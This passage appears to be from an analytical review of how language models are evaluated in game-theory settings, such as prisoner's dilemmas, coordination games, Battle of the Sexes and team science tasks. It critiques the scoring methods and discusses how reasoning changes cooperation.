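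However, the coordination score does not measure coordination very well. It is the share of rounds in which both players choose the same option, so in the two stag hunts, two players who both choose hare score as well as two who both choose stag. The category has only one focal-point game. It also includes matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which two players who follow the equilibrium match half the time.

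Averaging these games also narrows the spread of scores. If each game has two options and counts equally, a player who chooses at random scores 0.5. A player who always matches in five games and matches half the time in matching pennies scores (5 + 0.5)/6, or about 0.92. The models' scores, from 0.62 to 0.85, cover more than half of that gap, so the models differ more than they appear to from the raw scores.

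Most of the games also lasted ten rounds, and players could see all the earlier rounds, so an average over the ten mixes the ability to anticipate a stranger with the ability to follow an existing pattern. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B tended to choose different options from their partners in the first round of a repeated Battle of the Sexes. All the models improved in later rounds, but GPT-4o reached moderate coordination while Llama remained largely uncoordinated.

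The nine strongest models in Affonso's study needed only the second ability, because they played against fixed strategies, such as always choosing the same option or alternating between the two. First-round scores for pairs of different models would better show how models coordinate with strangers.

The cooperation rates also need careful interpretation. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93% of rounds after its partner cooperated and in 5% after its partner defected, so its average depends heavily on whom it played. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. In a pure common-interest game, players have no reason to abandon a working plan in the last round.

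### Does the prisoner's dilemma predict anything else?

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of repetition by using 1,535 scenarios that models play only once. Each scenario involves a risk from AI and follows the structure of one of six games. In one scenario, two rival defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Two copies of a model choose without communicating, and the pair succeeds if its choices produce the highest total payoff.

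One of the six games is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Another, No Conflict, has an obvious best choice and tests whether models understand the task. It is not in the table because nearly every model got a perfect score.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Battle of the Sexes | Stag hunt | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 68% | 70% | 91% |
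| GPT-4o | 79% | 88% | 45% | 72% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 79% | 57% | 31% | 92% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 50% | 20% | 88% |
| Qwen3 30B | 13% | 44% | 28% | 38% | 50% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 77% | 47% | 57% | 80% |
| Correlation with the prisoner's dilemma | – | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.04 |

The last row gives the correlation between the two scores across all 15 models, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. It is 0.04, so success in the prisoner's dilemma was almost unrelated to success in the coordination game. Grok 4.1 Fast almost never cooperated but usually coordinated, while GPT-4o did better in the dilemma than in the coordination game. With only 15 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. Leaving out Qwen3 30B, the worst coordinator, changes the estimate from 0.04 to −0.25.

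The stronger correlation with the stag hunt makes sense because a player who cooperates alone does badly in both games. A model's choices in a prisoner's dilemma may therefore give some indication of whether it will risk relying on its partner.

Some of the coordination scores reflect the models' habit of choosing whichever option came first. They often did this, and both copies saw the options in the same order. In a version of the game with explicit payoffs, shuffling the options lowered the average success rate of 85% by 10.5 percentage points. The rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by only 3 to 6 points, so these models evidently relied more on what the options meant.

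Conflicting preferences make the task much harder. Copies of a model succeeded in 47% of the Battles of the Sexes, compared with 80% of the coordination games. To match, one copy has to choose its favourite while the other gives way, so identical copies that choose independently succeed at most half the time, as in the XOR game. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 68%, so they must have used something else, such as a detail in the story that made one option stand out.

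Messages can even do harm when players' interests conflict. In Chicken, exchanging messages raised the crash rate from 6% to 26%. A model that expected its partner to swerve often drove straight. In a pure common-interest game, a player who learns its partner's plan never has a reason to work against that plan.

The prisoner's dilemma scores are not stable either. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, about 91% of the time. An evaluator testing a model in a social dilemma has to choose how to describe the dilemma, and that choice can affect the result more than the choice of model.

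### When a high score means defection

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) appear to reach the opposite conclusion from Affonso. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played two-player games from several families, each for ten rounds. The models did well in the prisoner's dilemma family and poorly in games like the Battle of the Sexes.

The difference comes largely from the scoring method, which divided a player's points by the most that player could have earned. If mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points and defecting against a cooperator earns 3, two players who always cooperate score 67% each, while a player who exploits a partner in every round scores 100%. GPT-4 scored well mainly because it defected. After a partner defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. It became more forgiving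 when told in the prompt that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a partner that alternated between the two options, which is how people often solve the game. It failed even though it could predict its partner's choices, and it coordinated better when asked to state a prediction before choosing.

All three models did best in "win-win" games, where both players prefer the same outcome. The weakness Akata and colleagues found was in coordinating when preferences conflict, so the models could still be good at Hi-Lo. The games they used have no ties between outcomes, so we cannot tell from the study how the models would do in the matching game.

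### From economic games to scientific teams

The best candidate for a counterexample comes from *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, by Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026). They tested 41 open models in six economic games, then formed four teams from copies of each model. The teams prepared a dataset, built a statistical model, evaluated it and wrote a report, all on one shared budget. The agents had no private rewards, so the task comes close to a pure common-interest game.

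Another language model graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness. The table shows how much each grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when a model's behaviour in a game was one standard deviation higher. The analysis controlled for the model's size, whether it was a reasoning model, and its scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. It also controlled for conditions such as the task, the budget and the size of the teams.

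| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link: effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Collective Risk: contribution | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-Ring: units withdrawn | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Common pool: units taken | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (unclear) |
| Common pool with fines: units taken | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Public goods: contribution to the group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

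Only the O-Ring game gave clear results in the same direction for all three grades. In this game, two teams of five share a pool of 200 units. Each player withdraws up to 10 units to do their part of the work and loses one point per unit withdrawn. To calculate a team's output, divide each member's withdrawal by 10, multiply the five results together, then multiply by the fraction of the pool that remains and by 1,000. If both teams produce at least 50, every player earns 20 points.

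If everyone withdraws 6 units, each team produces 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.6⁵, or about 54, and each player ends up with 14 points. A player who withdraws only 5 lowers their team's output to about 46, so nobody gets the reward and that player ends up with −5. Nobody gains by doing less than their share, which makes O-Ring an assurance game and not a social dilemma. A player who withdraws more than 6 when the others withdraw 6 only wastes their own points. Heavy withdrawal may therefore reflect poor judgement or distrust of teammates more than greed.

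Two of the other games, Weakest-Link and Collective Risk, are also closer to assurance games. Weakest-Link is the minimum-effort game. In Collective Risk, ten players must contribute a total of 100 tokens over ten rounds or face a 50% chance of losing their savings. If everyone gives 10 of their 100 tokens, they keep 90 each. If one player gives nothing while the others still give 10, the group falls short and that player can expect to keep only 50. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) notes that the risk of collective failure can turn a temptation to defect into a coordination problem.

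The remaining games are the public goods game and the two common-pool games, in which players gain by taking from a shared resource that would be worth more if they left it alone. These three are the real social dilemmas, and their results are inconsistent. Of the eight clear associations with the grades, three linked more generous behaviour to a better grade and five linked it to a worse one.

The two common-pool games also have large coefficients with opposite signs. Kumar and colleagues suggest that what matters is how models respond to the threat of punishment. But such pairs often appear when two measures overlap, in which case neither coefficient is very informative alone. A model that took one standard deviation more than average in both games would have a predicted quality grade only 0.13 higher.

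The 3,473 data points are also weaker evidence than that many independent ones would be, because game scores differ only between the 41 models, each tested under about 85 conditions. The main equation has no separate term for each model, so if a model writes good reports for a reason the controls miss, the analysis still treats its roughly 85 results as independent evidence. Even a correlation of 0.1 among the unexplained parts of a model's results would make the margins of error about three times as wide. The O-Ring associations would still hold with margins that wide, but none of the Weakest-Link associations would.

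It is less clear why O-Ring predicts anything. Kumar and colleagues interpret it as a measure of how well models conserve a shared resource. But at the prices in the study, a run with typical token use cost about 15 cents, and the smallest budget was 50 cents. Budget size had no clear effect on any grade. Most teams were probably never short of money, so a better explanation may be a more general skill, such as judging how much effort a task needs.

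Some small models also seem to have chosen large numbers whatever the game. They put in almost the maximum effort in Weakest-Link, took almost the maximum from the common pool, and gave 8.7 to 9.8 tokens a round in Collective Risk, where an average of 1 was enough. In Weakest-Link this habit looks like excellent coordination, so it may partly explain why 64% of play in that game came close to the best joint outcome, compared with 2.4% in public goods and 0.5% in the common-pool game. Reversing the scale, so that 0 meant full effort, would show how much of the difference is real.

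The study is therefore good evidence that a game that is inexpensive to run can help predict teamwork, but weak evidence that a social dilemma can. A stronger test would add a matching game and a version of O-Ring with identical payoffs, and check whether they predict the grades better than the public goods game does. It would also use teams that mix different models, since every team in this study consisted of copies of one model.

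### What reasoning changes

The clearest support for the claim that better reasoners cooperate less comes from social dilemmas that models play once. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* compared models with and without explicit reasoning in 100 trials of each game.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods |
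|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Cooperation fell in every pair, though only slightly for Claude. Prompting GPT-4o to reason in 15 steps had a similar effect, lowering its cooperation in the public goods game from 96% to 33%. In repeated play, less cooperative groups earned fewer points. After ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents had earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents had earned 740.

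*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this trend as a safety concern, but its own six models did not show it. All six defected in one-shot dilemmas with or without reasoning, so there was no cooperation for reasoning to reduce.

The effect of reasoning also seems to depend on repetition. In Affonso's games, most of which lasted ten rounds, DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 (36.6% against 31.0%), although it had cooperated less in the one-shot games. Reasoning made almost no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5 and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate by only 2 points. Kumar and colleagues likewise found no clear tendency for reasoning models to play further from the best joint outcome.

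These results fit the incentives, since careful thought favours defection in a one-shot dilemma but can reveal its later cost in a repeated one.

Reasoning plays a different role in coordination games than in dilemmas. In the matching game, the payoffs do not favour any option, which may be why more reasoning did not reliably help models find focal points. Hanabi gives players clues to reason from, and reasoning models scored much higher there. A model that cooperates less in a one-shot dilemma may therefore be applying the same skill to a game in which the selfish choice is easy to find, so the drop is not evidence that it has become worse at working out what a partner means.

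### Several ways to cooperate

Stastny and colleagues offer another explanation for what prisoner's dilemmas miss. They think evaluations need games with several incompatible ways to cooperate, and partners that trained separately. Mixed-motive games can provide both.

One study trained agents on a repeated Battle of the Sexes in which the players receive 4 and 1 if both choose one option, 2 each if both choose the other, and nothing if their choices differ. The agents learned with LOLA, a method in which each agent takes into account how its own behaviour will change what its partner learns. Agents that had trained together averaged 2.69 and 1.34 per round. Agents from different training runs averaged 1.30 and 0.70 when paired, which is less than the 1.5 and 0.75 that two players choosing at random would average.

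*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) reports that the same method caused no such problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where every mixed pair cooperated. An evaluator who used only that game would have concluded that these agents cooperate well with unfamiliar partners.

Another experiment shows where the clash came from. Stastny and colleagues trained agents to pursue a chosen standard of fairness and punish partners who departed from it. Some agents aimed for the highest total payoff and others for equal payoffs.

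| Pair in the repeated Battle of the Sexes | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained, both aiming for the highest total | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Separately trained, both aiming for equal payoffs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Separately trained, with different aims | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Separate training did almost no harm when the designers had chosen the same standard. When the designers had chosen different standards, both agents got nothing, although each was pursuing an outcome that many people would call fair.

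Skills that help in a social dilemma can make such clashes worse. Retaliation, for example, discourages cheating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* describes agents that mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for defection and retaliated, although the partner was trying to cooperate. Models that rarely forgive, such as GPT-4 in the experiments by Akata and colleagues, could have the same problem.

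There is some evidence that language models do worse with unfamiliar partners in both classes of game. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tested every pairing of 23 models in four games, including public goods and word guessing, and found that similar models cooperated more. In GT-HARMBENCH, pairs of different models scored 6 percentage points lower on average than pairs of copies. The most cooperative models accounted for most of that drop, so it probably came more from partners that defected or played safe than from clashing conventions.

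Stastny and colleagues are right that a game can test coordination even when the players' interests conflict. But the conflict makes failures harder to explain, because two agents that mismatch in the Battle of the Sexes may have misjudged each other or may both have held out for the outcome they preferred. An evaluator could separate the two causes by having the same pairs play both a matching game and a Battle of the Sexes. Agents that fail only in the Battle of the Sexes probably have trouble compromising, while agents that fail in both have no reliable way to predict what an unfamiliar partner will choose.
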